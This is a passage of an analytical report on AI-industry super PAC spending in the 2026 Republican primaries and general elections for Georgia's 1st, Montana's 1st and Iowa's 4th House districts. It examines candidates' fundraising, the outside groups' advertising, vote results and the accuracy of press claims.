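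Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had pulled back because the public had turned against AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, said AI companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and automation. In a poll by Data for Progress, about three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had backed. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote, so the true effect is probably much smaller.

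The 5% figure is weaker evidence of a retreat than it looks. Leading the Future had favoured primaries in safe seats from the start, so it would have spent little on contested general elections even if it had no worries about public opinion.

Leading the Future's network had $34 million in cash at its last report before the end of October, more than four times what it had spent on the general election. A spokesperson for Public First said that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were leaving, but Public First is a rival and has an interest in saying so. The network was also still advertising. Building the Future, a new affiliate that promotes data centres, began running ads in mid-October and spent $2.5 million, according to Citation Needed.

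In Montana, American Mission's reported spending for Flint was the same in October as in late May. The group had paid for advertising and mail to help Flint win the nomination, then apparently spent nothing more for the general election.

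## Jim Kingston in Georgia's 1st District

American Mission spent more in Georgia's 1st District than in either of the other two races. The district covers the southeast corner of the state and includes Savannah and its port, but much of the rest is farmland, timber and small towns. Republicans had held the seat since 1993, first Jack Kingston, for 22 years, and then Buddy Carter. Carter announced in May 2025 that he would run for the Senate. He finished third in that primary a year later with 25.1% of the vote, according to Coastal Courier's *Liberty voters back primary winners, leaders* (2026).

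Six Republicans ran for the seat he was leaving. Jim Kingston, Jack's son, was a 35-year-old insurance salesman who had never run for office. Pat Farrell had spent more than 20 years on the county commission in Chatham County, which includes Savannah. Kandiss Taylor, a public school educator from rural Appling County, had run for governor in 2022. The others were Brian Montgomery, a retired Army officer; Krista Penn, a former Navy nurse; and Eugene Yu, a businessman who had lost four races for Congress. All five of Kingston's rivals promised to advance President Trump's agenda, so the candidates offered Republican voters few policy differences.

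### Kingston's advantages before the pledge

Kingston had far more money than his rivals before Leading the Future announced anything. His campaign held $1.38 million at the end of 2025, according to *Top Republican stumps for Kingston* (2026) from The Current GA, a coastal Georgia news outlet. Farrell held $465,285, and the other four had about $185,000 between them. Voters also knew Kingston's surname from his father's 11 terms.

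Jim Kingston's endorsements came from the party's national leadership and its donors. The anti-tax group Club for Growth endorsed him on 31 March, six days before the pledge (Club for Growth, 2026). Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee and a former colleague of Jack Kingston's, had given the campaign $9,000 through two committees in December. Jordan came to Savannah to speak for Jim Kingston in the week of the pledge.

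Trump endorsed Kingston on 14 April, eight days after the pledge, as The Current GA's *Trump endorses Jim Kingston for Coastal Georgia congressional seat* (2026) reported. The same day, he endorsed another Republican whom American Mission supported, Houston Gaines in the 10th District. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump endorses Republican front-runners in Georgia races for US House* (2026) described both men as establishment candidates whose challengers were running as conservative outsiders.

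Leading the Future therefore committed itself to Kingston before Trump had publicly endorsed him. That made Kingston a slightly riskier choice than Flint or McGowan, who already had Trump's endorsement, but his lead in money kept the risk small. American Mission did not pay for any advertising until 17 April, three days after Trump's post, so the network could still have changed its mind if Trump had chosen somebody else.

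### What Kingston has said about AI

Kingston appears to have taken no public position on AI regulation, data centres or state AI laws during the primary. In an April interview with the Coastal Courier (*Kingston aims to stand out in crowded field of 1st District candidates*), he promised to scale back federal regulation and taxes, worried that newcomers might turn southeast Georgia into "another California", and said the region should stay friendly to business. Someone with those views could easily oppose California's AI laws too, but Kingston did not make that connection.

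His supporters described him in equally general terms. In its endorsement, Club for Growth predicted that he would cut taxes and regulation and promote competition in American industry. *Meet Jim*, the biography on his campaign's website, covers his childhood near Savannah, his school sports teams and a decade of helping other Republicans win elections.

The only public evidence that Kingston favoured a national AI framework is Zac Moffatt's statement to Fox News that all three candidates understood the need for one. Moffatt presumably had some reason to think so, and candidates often tell interest groups things in private that they don't say at rallies, but voters could not have checked his claim.

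### A question about Silicon Valley money

Taylor questioned Kingston on 26 April in the only televised debate of the Republican primary. According to the transcript of Atlanta Press Club's *Georgia Congressional District One Republicans* (2026), she said that local people were fighting solar farms and data centres, and that Fox News had reported that Kingston "took $1.5 million from Silicon Valley to push their agenda". She asked how anyone in the district could trust him to protect their interests.

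Kingston replied that this was untrue and that nobody had paid him millions of dollars. He said that 90% of his donations came from Georgia and that half came from people who had never given to a political campaign before.

Taylor got two details wrong. The $1.5 million was for three candidates, and a super PAC cannot legally give money to a candidate. Kingston was right to deny that he had taken the money, but his answer was misleading because his figures covered only donations to his own campaign. He did not mention that American Mission had already made both of its payments to support him, the second six days earlier. He also did not say what he thought about data centres.

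In her rebuttal, Taylor joked that Kingston would have to sue Fox News, then moved on to the local party meetings he had missed. The panel's journalists did not return to the subject.

Data centres might have been a good issue for a challenger. WABE's *Bottoms, Jackson offer competing visions on data centers, Medicaid expansion* (2026) reported opposition to them in city halls across Georgia. In 2026, state legislators from both parties supported bills to restrain new projects, but none passed. Taylor, however, had raised only $92,438 by 29 April and had less than $4,000 left, so she had little means of repeating the charge to people who had not watched the debate. American Mission spent about ten times what she had raised to support Kingston.

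### "The Atlanta candidate"

Kingston's rivals and the local press were much more interested in where he lived. Farrell called him "the Atlanta candidate" in the debate, and Taylor said Kingston had moved his voter registration to Savannah just before announcing his campaign.

The registration record supports the date she gave. The Current GA's *Kingston campaign gets Trump nod amid questions about ties to father district* (2026) found that Kingston had updated his registration on 16 May 2025, listing a house owned by his mother as his residence and an Atlanta condominium as his mailing address. His campaign manager said he had returned to Savannah full time during the pandemic. Three other people told the outlet that he had started to be there regularly only around the time the campaign began.

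He also avoided most unscripted events. His campaign repeatedly turned down interview requests from The Current GA, and he seldom went to the candidate forums that county Republican parties organised. At one in Blackshear in February, his name card hung in front of an empty chair. He answered in the debate that he had spoken to several smaller local papers and had the support of more than 50 elected officials and 11 of the district's 12 Republican sheriffs.

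Local readers heard a great deal about Kingston's father but very little about American Mission, the largest outside spender in the race. The Current GA's profile raised the question of whether Kingston would represent the district's rural counties or moneyed interests in Savannah and Washington. It did not mention the almost $1 million from American Mission, which is funded by Silicon Valley investors, although this was an obvious place to do so. The Current GA's *Kingston challenged in first face-to-face candidate debate* (2026) also left out Taylor's question about the money, even though the outlet's editor had been on the debate panel.

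### The advertisements and the other outside groups

Nobody seems to have published the text of American Mission's advertisements for Kingston. Production was less than 1% of the group's spending on him, so American Mission probably made a few simple advertisements and ran them often.

The best guide to what the Kingston advertisements said is American Mission's Texas advertising in March, which called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and barely mentioned AI. Trump used the same phrase about Kingston in his endorsement. The Kingston advertisements probably featured that endorsement and, less certainly, didn't discuss AI regulation, but both are guesses.

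Club for Growth's super PAC and its affiliates spent more than $275,000 on the race. Citation Needed's *Georgia* puts total PAC spending in the district at $1.4 million, about two-thirds of it from American Mission. Other groups, which Citation Needed does not name, spent the remaining $100,000 to $200,000.

None of the AI super PACs opposed Kingston, according to Transformer. Defending Our Values, the Republican super PAC tied to Public First, stayed out of Kingston's race but spent $501,839 supporting John Cowan in Georgia's 11th District, where Cowan won his runoff by almost two to one.

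The super PAC American Mission spent $960,428 supporting Kingston in the primary, more than the $913,390 his own campaign had spent by 29 April. The five rival campaigns had spent a total of $1.07 million by the same date. Together, Kingston's campaign and American Mission had spent more than three times as much as Farrell's campaign.

### The primary and Georgia's majority rule

Kingston won the primary on 19 May with 52.4% of the vote, three times Farrell's share.

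| Candidate | Raised by 29 April | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Kingston | $1,862,606 | 37,025 | 52.4% |
| Pat Farrell | $656,764 | 12,193 | 17.2% |
| Kandiss Taylor | $92,438 | 8,875 | 12.6% |
| Brian Montgomery | $267,832 | 7,088 | 10.0% |
| Eugene Yu | $143,070 | 3,083 | 4.4% |
| Krista Penn | $21,417 | 2,428 | 3.4% |

Georgia requires a majority to win a primary, so without one Kingston would have faced a runoff on 16 June despite his 35-point lead. In many states, that lead alone would have won him the nomination. The Current GA wrote after the primary that the only real question had been whether Kingston would avoid a runoff.

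Kingston avoided a runoff by 2.4 percentage points. He received 3,358 more votes than his five opponents combined, so if 1,679 of his voters had chosen one of the others, he would have faced Farrell in June. He would have been the strong favourite in the runoff, but he would have had to pay for another month of campaigning, and his opponents' supporters could have united behind Farrell.

The district's Democratic primary shows that a first-round leader can lose the runoff. Joyce Griggs, a retired lawyer who had run for the seat several times before, led an eight-candidate field with 34.5%, almost 10 points ahead of Amanda Hollowell. Hollowell then won the runoff by 12,618 votes to 11,206, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2026). The two cases are only loosely comparable, because Griggs had a much smaller lead than Kingston and was much further from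 a majority.

Kingston's absence from local party events seems to have done him little harm. Taylor had said in the debate that Kingston failed to turn up in Camden, Ware and Glynn counties, but Kingston led there by 49, 28 and 40 points, according to Decision Desk HQ's *Vote History* (2026). His lead was only 21 points in Chatham County, where he grew up and where Farrell had been a commissioner. The voters who knew Farrell best may have been harder to win over with advertising, although Farrell's following is enough to explain the difference.

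The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *U.S. House District 1* (2026) attributed Kingston's front-runner status to his name, his fundraising and Trump's endorsement. He had all three without American Mission's help, so it is hard to tell whether the group's money secured his majority.

### A narrow win in a safe seat

Hollowell, chief of campaigns at the racial justice organisation Color of Change, started the general election as a clear underdog, according to The Current GA's *Hollowell overtakes Griggs in Coastal Georgia congressional race* (2026). Ballotpedia's *Georgia's 1st Congressional District election, 2026* reports that three established forecasters rated the seat Solid or Safe Republican. Decision Desk HQ was slightly less certain, rating it Likely Republican in July.

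Kingston also outspent Hollowell. His campaign spent $1.17 million between the end of April and mid-October, while Hollowell's had spent $214,978 over the whole election up to that point.

Republicans had one sign of trouble before the election. Democrats cast 45% of the votes in the two parties' House primaries in May, while their candidate had won only 38% against Carter in November 2024. Primary turnout is a poor predictor, partly because it depends on which other contests are on the ballot, but in this race it was much closer to the November 2026 result than the forecasters' ratings were.

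Kingston beat Hollowell by 140,266 votes to 132,611, or 51.4% to 48.6%. Vimalanathan and Harwell (2026), in *Jim Kingston defeats Hollowell in tight Coastal Georgia election*, reported the morning after the election that he had about 51.4% in the early count. Hollowell led for more than three hours on election night, until about 10:20 p.m. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Jim Kingston avoids upset in Coastal Georgia U.S. House race*, called the contest the district's closest House race in decades. Trump had attacked Hollowell as a "radical" on the eve of the vote, which she took as proof that Republicans were worried.

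| Election | Republican | Republican share | Democratic share | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Buddy Carter | 62.0% | 38.0% | 24.0 points |
| November 2026 | Jim Kingston | 51.4% | 48.6% | 2.8 points |

Most of that fall came from the national and state mood. Democrats won every statewide office in Georgia and about 56% of all votes cast for the House there. The Republican share of the statewide House vote fell by 8.7 points from 2024, and the same fall in the 1st District would have left Kingston with about 53%. He did roughly two points worse than that. The loss of an incumbent could account for the gap, since Carter had been on the ballot in 2024. The Republican share fell by 7.7 points in Georgia's 3rd District, where Republican incumbent Brian Jack was running, and by 10.6 points in the 1st. Kingston's weaknesses as a candidate may also have contributed, but the two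 effects can't be separated using one result.

Pack and Steinhauser's description of the district as "reliably Republican" was reasonable in April. The party had won the seat 17 times in a row, most recently by 24 points. It won again in November despite a terrible year for Georgia Republicans, but the seat was less safe than the description suggested. If 3,828 of Kingston's voters, fewer than 3% of them, had switched to Hollowell, Kingston would have lost after American Mission spent almost $1 million to help him win the nomination.

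## Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st District

American Mission spent less on Aaron Flint than on Kingston. Flint won his primary comfortably and then lost in November. His district covers 16 counties in western Montana and includes the university cities of Missoula and Bozeman, the old mining city of Butte, and Flathead County, the area's largest Republican stronghold. Representative Ryan Zinke, a Republican first elected there in 2022, announced on 2 March 2026 that he would not run again, citing his health.

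All the Republicans running to succeed Zinke entered the race in the last two days before the 4 March filing deadline, while some Democrats had already been campaigning for more than a year, as Thomas noted in *Western Congressional Race May be Democrats' Last Best Chance*.

### Flint's position before the pledge

Zinke had picked Flint as his successor and endorsed him at once. Within 24 hours, President Trump, Governor Greg Gianforte, Montana's entire congressional delegation (including Senator Tim Sheehy) and most statewide elected officials had also backed him, according to Drew (2026), in *Flint wins GOP nomination for western Montana's US House seat*. Lutey (2026), in *Western District House candidate Aaron Flint comes out swinging*, called this "political shock and awe". Leading the Future announced its support five weeks later.

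Flint, who was 46, had never run for office, but he had been Zinke's state director and the communications director of Gianforte's 2016 campaign for governor. He had also served for more than 20 years in the Army National Guard and Reserves, including in Iraq and Afghanistan. Many Republican voters knew him from the statewide talk radio programme he had hosted for 17 years. Three days after Zinke's announcement, *Montana's Trump?* (Hansen, 2026) described Flint as a leading candidate to succeed Zinke.

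Flint raised about $454,000 in March and had $429,000 of it left at the end of the month, according to Montana Free Press' *Election 2026 Guide* (2026). His best-known rival, Christi Jacobsen, had raised $260,000.

Jacobsen was Montana's secretary of state and had the best electoral record of the four Republicans. In both 2020 and 2024 she won more votes than anyone else on the Montana ballot, including Trump. Al Olszewski, an orthopaedic surgeon and former state legislator, had lost the 2022 primary to Zinke by a few thousand votes and said he had been planning to challenge him again. The fourth candidate was Ray Curtis.

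The Fox News article was right that Flint faced primary challengers, and two of them were serious, but he was the favourite by early April.

The state party held the only scheduled Republican debate in Bozeman on 21 April, and Jacobsen and Curtis did not attend. Flint and Olszewski mostly discussed jobs in natural resources, housing costs and the war with Iran. Both wanted to stop members of Congress from trading stocks. Lutey reported in *GOP congressional candidates Aaron Flint and Al Olszewski face off in Bozeman* that Flint brought up Trump's endorsement at least eight times in about 90 minutes. American Mission's first payment for Flint is dated two days after the debate.

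### What Flint said about AI and data centres

Flint said little about AI's effects, but more than Kingston did. He made his clearest statement on 30 April, at a meeting with three conservation groups in Bozeman. Reaney reported in *Aaron Flint talks conservation, finding common ground in Bozeman roundtable* that somebody asked him about building data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need to train and run their models.

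Flint said of data centres, "We need them," but added that this "doesn't mean we need them in Montana." He said the state should stop any that would raise electricity prices, use up water or disturb people's way of life. He also said the United States had to keep its technological lead, calling quantum computing "the next space race" and warning that China or Russia could get ahead and gain control of American data.

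The second half of that answer resembles Leading the Future's argument about competition with China, but it does not express support for a national framework that would override state AI laws. Someone could believe both that America must stay ahead of China and that Montana's legislature should write its own rules for AI. As with Kingston, the only public evidence that Flint wanted federal preemption is Zac Moffatt's claim that he did.

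Flint did not seem keen to campaign on AI either. In March, Montana Free Press asked the candidates to name two issues unique to Montana that they would address. Data centres were a plausible answer by then, but Flint chose access to public land and the decline of the timber industry. He had little reason to mention AI in his other written answers, which were about war powers, rural hospitals and the cost of housing.

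### American Mission's advertisements

American Mission's $590,428 for Flint was 30% more than his own campaign had raised by the end of March.

Many people in Montana vote by post, and the group seems to have timed its mail accordingly. The first of its three mailings in May is dated the 8th, when election offices were due to start sending out absentee ballots, and the last is dated two weeks before the primary ended. A leaflet is probably more effective if it arrives in the same week as a ballot than if it arrives a month before.

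Press coverage of the race does not quote the advertisements, but they were probably similar to the network's advertising elsewhere. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against midterm candidates and found that the AI-funded groups' advertisements often did not mention AI. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate praised a candidate for having "fought back against MAGA".

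Wieder came to the same conclusion about both AI networks in *'I got crushed'*, a Los Angeles Times article from June, and described their wording as very generic. American Mission's advertisements for Flint therefore probably presented him as a Trump-endorsed conservative, especially since Flint himself often mentioned the endorsement. It is harder to guess whether any of the advertisements mentioned AI, but the network had little to gain from raising the subject while Montanans were arguing about data centres.

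### The primary of 2 June

Trump repeated his endorsement on the eve of the vote. The Associated Press called the race for Flint less than an hour after the polls closed, Lutey reported in *Republican Aaron Flint and Democrat Sam Forstag win Western District House primaries*. The Montana Secretary of State's *2026 Statewide Primary Election Canvass* (2026), from Jacobsen's own office, gives the certified result.

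| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Flint | 41,170 | 50.1% |
| Christi Jacobsen | 18,877 | 23.0% |
| Al Olszewski | 16,686 | 20.3% |
| Ray Curtis | 5,479 | 6.7% |

Flint received 128 more votes than his three opponents combined and led Jacobsen by 22,293 votes, or 27 percentage points. Under Georgia's rules, he would have faced Jacobsen in a runoff if 64 of his voters had chosen one of his opponents instead. In Montana, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Sam Forstag won the Democratic nomination the same day with 37%.

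A small effect on the vote from American Mission's large campaign in Georgia could have spared Kingston a second election and another month of campaigning, while an equally small effect from its other large campaign, in Montana, would have changed only whether Flint got more than half the vote.

Flint led in 15 of the district's 16 counties and lost the other, Pondera, to Jacobsen by five votes. Only part of Pondera is in the district. Flint won 58% of the vote in Gallatin County, which includes Bozeman, and 52% in both Missoula and Flathead counties. Olszewski, who had led the Flathead County party, finished almost 5,000 votes behind him there.

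Flint said the quick call showed the strength of his endorsements from Trump and Zinke. But Olszewski told Wieder that a grassroots candidate could not compete with that much money, and added, "I got crushed." Wieder reported that American Mission spent $877,000, which is probably too high, but even the lower total came to about $7 for every vote cast in the Republican primary.

Olszewski had good reason to feel outspent, but the AI money does not explain why he also finished behind Jacobsen, whom American Mission did not support. Flint had nearly every important Republican endorsement in the state before the group spent anything.

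### How safe the seat was in April

Fox News overstated the Republican advantage in Montana's 1st when it described all three districts as "reliably Republican", as the district's 2024 results show. Ballotpedia's *DCCC and NRCC both target open seat in Montana's 1st Congressional District* reports those results.

| Contest in the district, November 2024 | Republican | Democrat | Republican margin |
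|---|---|---|---|
| President | Donald Trump, 54% | Kamala Harris, 43% | 11 points |
| House | Ryan Zinke, 52% | Monica Tranel, 45% | 7 points |
| Senate | Tim Sheehy, 49% | Jon Tester, 50% | –1 point |

Trump's 11-point win in the district is the best evidence for Fox's description. But Zinke, an incumbent who had served in Trump's first cabinet, won by only seven points on the same day, and the Democratic senator Jon Tester carried the district while losing the state. Fox used the same label for Georgia's 1st District, a very different seat that Republicans had won by 24 points that year.

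Tester's result showed that enough people in the district were willing to vote for Trump and a Democrat on the same ballot to decide a close race. But Tester was a well-known senator with a reputation as a moderate, and an unknown Democrat could not expect to do as well. Matt Rains, one of Forstag's rivals for the nomination, used Tester's record to argue that only a certain type of Democrat could win there.

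Zinke's departure weakened the Republicans further by removing the advantage of incumbency. Thomas reported that no sitting House member from Montana had lost a re-election campaign in at least 80 years. Polls also showed Trump's approval falling nationally, although it remained positive in Montana.

Both national parties treated the seat as competitive. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which runs the party's House campaigns, had included it that spring in a list of 44 "Districts in Play". Its Republican counterpart, the NRCC (2026), said Flint would "keep Montana red" when it added him to a support programme for candidates on 27 April, three weeks after the Fox article. Parties do not usually need to give such help in seats they regard as safe.

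Opinions differed on how competitive the district was. Lutey wrote in April that Republicans had had "comfortable wins" there since 2022, which overstates a seven-point margin. The Pulp's *Staking a claim in Butte* called the district solidly but not overwhelmingly Republican, even without Zinke. The four forecasters that Ballotpedia listed all still rated it Likely Republican on 21 July. That rating means that one party has a clear advantage but could lose, and is a step below the Solid or Safe ratings that three forecasters gave Kingston's seat.

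Primary turnout gave Republicans no new reason to worry. Democrats cast 46% of the votes in the two parties' House primaries, almost exactly their share of the two-party vote against Zinke in 2024. Both primaries had four candidates, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

"Republican-leaning" would have been an accurate description in April. The difference matters because the case for spending in a primary depends on the nominee winning the general election. Leading the Future took a larger risk in Montana than in Georgia or Iowa, and figures that were already public showed this.

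### Data centres in the district's campaigns

By the spring, the district had two disputes over proposed data centres. The company Krambu wanted to build one at a former timber mill in Bonner, just outside Missoula. The Missoula radio station KGVO reported that the county was reviewing a third application for the project, which residents opposed because of its noise and the heat it might add to the Blackfoot River. Residents in Butte were organising against another proposal. A much larger project, at Broadview near Billings, was in Montana's other House district but drew attention across the state.

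The subject came up first among the Democrats. Russell Cleveland, one of the four candidates, said party leaders had warned him to be careful about criticising data centres, at the request of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. The federation's Montana branch had endorsed Forstag, and Cleveland said this raised a question about Forstag's integrity. Forstag replied that wealthier people were attacking the only working-class candidate for having union support. According to the Missoula Current, Cleveland and the former firearms executive Ryan Busse also attacked Forstag over "dark money", political spending whose donors are secret.

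Forstag's position on data centres was quite close to Flint's, except on union labour. Forstag's website called for strict federal requirements and said that any data centre in Montana should provide its own power, cool its computers without wasting water and employ local union labour. Flint wanted to stop projects that would push up electricity prices or consume water.

Trump made the subject more awkward for Flint on 31 August, when he wrote that communities that refused data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". Flint was relying heavily on Trump's support but was more cautious about data centres than Trump was. Seth Bodnar, an independent Senate candidate, replied to Trump the same day that Montanans were not backwards for asking who would pay if wells ran dry and electricity bills doubled, according to the television station KTVH.

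In their televised debate on 13 October, Flint and Forstag each accused the other of being too soft on data centres (Lloyd, 2026, *Sparks fly between Flint and Forstag in MT-01 debate*). Leading the Future had chosen Flint for being "pro-innovation", yet he was competing with Forstag, a supporter of Bernie Sanders, to sound tougher on data centres.

But the dispute over data centres is separate from the one over preemption. The White House's recommendations would let states decide where data centres go, so Flint could have opposed every project in Montana and still voted for the national framework the network wanted. Neither candidate seems to have made an issue of who should regulate AI itself.

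The hour-long debate was very bad-tempered, and data centres were only one of its subjects. Flint used the word "lobbyist" more than 25 times, according to Daily Montanan's *Flint, Forstag debate for Montana’s open Congressional seat* (2026). He was referring to Forstag's past work for the American Civil Liberties Union and other clients. Forstag accused Flint of "angry rhetoric" and of talking like a politician.

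### Guardrails Alliance's campaign against Flint

On 7 October, the tech workers' super PAC Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million on advertisements against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported: Flint; Jay Feely, a Republican in Arizona; and Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in California. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the advertisements were the group's first in a general election and would run online, on YouTube and on streaming television.

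Citation Needed lists $412,500 in spending for Flint, about a third of the announced total. Less than four weeks remained before the election on 3 November.

Curi did not quote the advertisements. Guardrails Alliance had good reason to tell Montanans about American Mission's money, because it had chosen its targets based on who supported them and its own poll suggested that support from an AI super PAC could lose a candidate votes. But its advertisements may instead have discussed data centres or the cost of living, since AI groups on both sides often avoided talking about AI itself.

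American Mission had no reported spending in response, so all the known AI super PAC money in the general election was against Flint. Curi reported that Greg Brockman had recently withdrawn a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers. The withdrawal may have made the network more careful, but it still had enough cash to match Guardrails Alliance many times over.

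The race was close before Guardrails Alliance announced anything, so the advertisements cannot have been the cause. Lutey wrote on 15 October that several polls since September had shown Flint and Forstag in a statistical tie. Democrats already had a good chance of winning when the group joined the contest.

### How far the AI money became an issue

Some of Flint's opponents used the money against him. Busse, who had finished second in the Democratic primary, made the most direct attack. In *Data Center Billionaires Brag About Buying A Congressional Candidate in Montana* (Busse, 2026), he wrote that Silicon Valley billionaires had bought Flint with a "$600k check" because they wanted a congressman who would fight new regulation.

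Busse had the amount about right, but American Mission had spent the money on its own advertising and mail, not given it to Flint. He also wrongly dated Leading the Future's launch to a voter backlash in 2026. It had launched in August 2025. His suggestion that the donors wanted access to Montana's land and water is speculation.

An anonymous satirical website, *Aaron Flint for Congress*, made a similar point. It listed Flint's backers, including "AI Industry" at $590,000 and "President Trump" at $1.5 million. The list is a poor guide to who supported Flint, since it also includes the campaign arm of an environmental group that normally backs Democrats. But it shows that someone thought the AI money was embarrassing enough to publicise.

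After the primary, the DCCC's attacks on Flint focused on the cost of living, health care cuts, the war with Iran, public lands and abortion. Forstag campaigned on labour, health care and taxes, according to *Can Sam Forstag’s working-class pitch prevail in tight U.S. House race?* (Lutey, 2026). His promise to refuse corporate PAC money and dark money put him in a good position to attack Flint's outside support, but AI was at most a small part of his campaign.

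AI money was a bigger issue in Montana than in Georgia, where the only public challenge seems to have been a single question from Kandiss Taylor in a debate. It was still a minor issue in Montana compared with data centres, which got much more attention. Many voters who disliked data centres may never have heard of American Mission.

### Forstag's win in November

Forstag was a 32-year-old union leader from Missoula and a smokejumper, a firefighter who parachutes into remote areas to put out wildfires. In the last quarter before the election he raised almost $1 million more than Flint. Republicans sent their most prominent people to help Flint, including the vice president, the speaker of the House and Trump, who held a rally in Kalispell on 14 October. Several forecasters still gave Forstag a slight advantage in the final days.

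Flint phoned Forstag to concede around midnight on election night, before the Associated Press had declared a winner. Forstag led by nine points at 12:50 a.m., after large early leads in Missoula and Gallatin counties, according to *Democrat Sam Forstag Declares Victory in Montana’s Western U.S. House Race* (Thomas, 2026). Flathead County was still counting at midnight, so the final margin was probably smaller.

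Montana had last elected a Democrat to the House in 1994, the year Forstag was born, as Mabie and Fairbanks noted in *Democrat Sam Forstag claims victory over Flint in Western House flip* (2026). But for most of that time the state had only one House seat, which also covered the more Republican east. This was only the third House election in the western district as currently drawn.

Thomas attributed Forstag's win mainly to a national wave against the Trump administration. She also pointed to his focus on the cost of living, his fundraising and his efforts to win over people outside his party. Marc Racicot, a former Republican governor, had endorsed him. Forstag credited Montanans who were "sick of a politics that puts working people last".

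The national swing against Republicans is the most convincing of these explanations. In Georgia's 1st District, the Republican margin fell by 21 points from 2024, and a fall half that size would have defeated Flint. His opponent's strengths may have widened his loss, but Flint was not an incumbent and was defending a seven-point lead in a year when Republicans lost ground in much safer places.

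## Chris McGowan in Iowa's 4th District

Iowa's 4th District was the safest of the three seats, and American Mission spent the least there. The district covers 36 counties in northern and western Iowa and has about 800,000 residents. Registered Republicans outnumber Democrats by more than 120,000, as Lear (2026) noted in *Iowa needs a happy warrior in Congress*, an opinion piece supporting the Democratic candidate. Representative Randy Feenstra, a Republican, won the seat by 37 points in 2022 and by 34 points in 2024, then gave it up to run for governor.

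Chris McGowan, a lawyer and Air National Guard veteran from Sioux City, was the first Republican to enter the race. He had led the Siouxland Chamber of Commerce since 2011, along with a nonprofit that promotes economic development in the region. According to The Gazette, he had been heavily involved in Republican politics for two decades before he took the chamber job, and in late 2024 he was mentioned as a possible lieutenant governor.

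### Why people expected a hard primary

The Republican nominee was almost certain to go to Congress, so the nomination was worth contesting. Matt Windschitl, the Iowa House majority leader and a member since 2007, entered in July 2025 and was then the best-known Republican in the race. By October there were five candidates. Hanson (2025) reported in *First public forum for GOP candidates seeking to replace Feenstra* that all of them appeared at a forum in the small town of Treynor.

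In an Iowa primary with more than two candidates, the party chooses the nominee if nobody gets more than 35% of the vote. For a House seat, it usually does this at a convention of delegates. A candidate could therefore have finished first on 2 June and still lost the nomination. Under that rule, advertising by an outside group might have mattered a great deal in a five-way race.

### Trump's consultants and Iowa Always

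Iowa Always, a super PAC supporting McGowan, registered with the FEC in July 2025, long before Leading the Future backed him. NOTUS's *Trump Consultants Rally Around Chris McGowan for Congress* said the primary would likely be "heated" and treated the group's staff as a sign that Trump's movement was starting to unite behind McGowan.

Three partners at the consulting firm Grassroots Targeting were to run Iowa Always. One, Tim Saler, had led the data team for Trump's 2024 campaign, and another, Juston Johnson, had run Trump's 2016 campaign in Iowa. Two of Trump's pollsters would handle its polling. Its mail consultant was a former business partner of James Blair, the White House deputy chief of staff. McGowan's own campaign team included Sam Clovis, a national co-chair of Trump's 2016 campaign.

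The super PAC's name matched McGowan's slogan and probably came from it. A photograph in Iowa Public Radio's *First GOP candidate enters the race for Iowa's 4th Congressional District* (2025) shows him at his June campaign launch beside a sign reading "America First, Iowa Always". The match is not evidence of illegal coordination, because anyone could have copied the phrase from a public event.

Jim Jordan, who later campaigned for Jim Kingston in Georgia, endorsed McGowan in October 2025, and the House Republican leaders Tom Emmer and Steve Scalise endorsed him before the end of the year. McGowan also had the most money, with $354,000 in hand at the end of December compared with $107,000 for Ryan Rhodes, according to KWIT's *McGowan of Sioux City leads all Iowa 4th congressional district candidates* (2026).

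McGowan announced Trump's endorsement late on 4 February 2026, after a phone call from the president, as McNett (2026) reported in *Sioux City’s Chris McGowan touts Trump endorsement in 4th Congressional District race*. The endorsement came two months before the AI network's pledge. Trump called McGowan "a WINNER" who would cut taxes and regulations.

### How the other candidates left

Five Republicans declared candidacies against McGowan, but none was still running when the filing period closed at 5 p.m. on 13 March 2026.

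| Candidate | Background | Left the race |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Larsen | Farmer and land appraiser | Late September 2025 |
| Douglas Jensen | Air Force veteran | 15 December 2025 |
| Matt Windschitl | State legislator and former House majority leader | 6 February 2026 |
| Christian Schlaefer | Software engineer | 9 March 2026 |
| Ryan Rhodes | Founder of the Iowa Tea Party | Between about 9 and 13 March 2026 |

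Larsen and Jensen had already left the race when Trump endorsed McGowan, so KIWA Radio's *Fourth District Congressional Race Features McGowan and Dawson* is only partly right that McGowan cleared the field after the endorsement. Larsen endorsed McGowan when he left, North Iowa Now (2025) reported. Jensen left because the military was sending his wife overseas, according to Hayworth's (2025) *Republican Jensen drops out of Iowa 4th congressional district race*.

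Trump's endorsement clearly pushed out Windschitl, the strongest of the five. He withdrew two days later, citing "recent developments in the race", and endorsed McGowan the same afternoon, according to Radio Iowa's *Windschitl ends campaign for Iowa's 4th district seat* (2026).

Schlaefer and Rhodes stayed in for another month. KIOW's *Republican Candidate Suspends Campaign in Iowa’s 4th District Race* (2026) reported that Schlaefer had raised very little money and said his campaign was "not where it needs to be". Rhodes apparently never submitted nomination papers, and he endorsed McGowan after withdrawing. Candidates needed 1,726 signatures to get on the ballot. McGowan's campaign said it had handed in more than 3,600, according to Western Iowa Today's *McGowan Files Papers to Run for U.S. House of Representatives*. The requirement may have helped end the two smaller campaigns, though neither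 man is known to have blamed it.

Trump's endorsement did not guarantee victory in Iowa that year. He endorsed Feenstra for governor four days before the primary, and Feenstra lost to the businessman Zach Lahn by 36.9% to 37.7%, according to BrownWinick's *Government Relations Update* (2026). That endorsement came too late to persuade rivals to leave the race, whereas McGowan received his before the filing period opened.

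### The claim that McGowan faced primary challengers

The Fox News article of 6 April wrongly said that all three candidates faced primary challengers. By then, McGowan's last opponents had been out of the race for more than three weeks, and it was too late for anyone else to get on the primary ballot.

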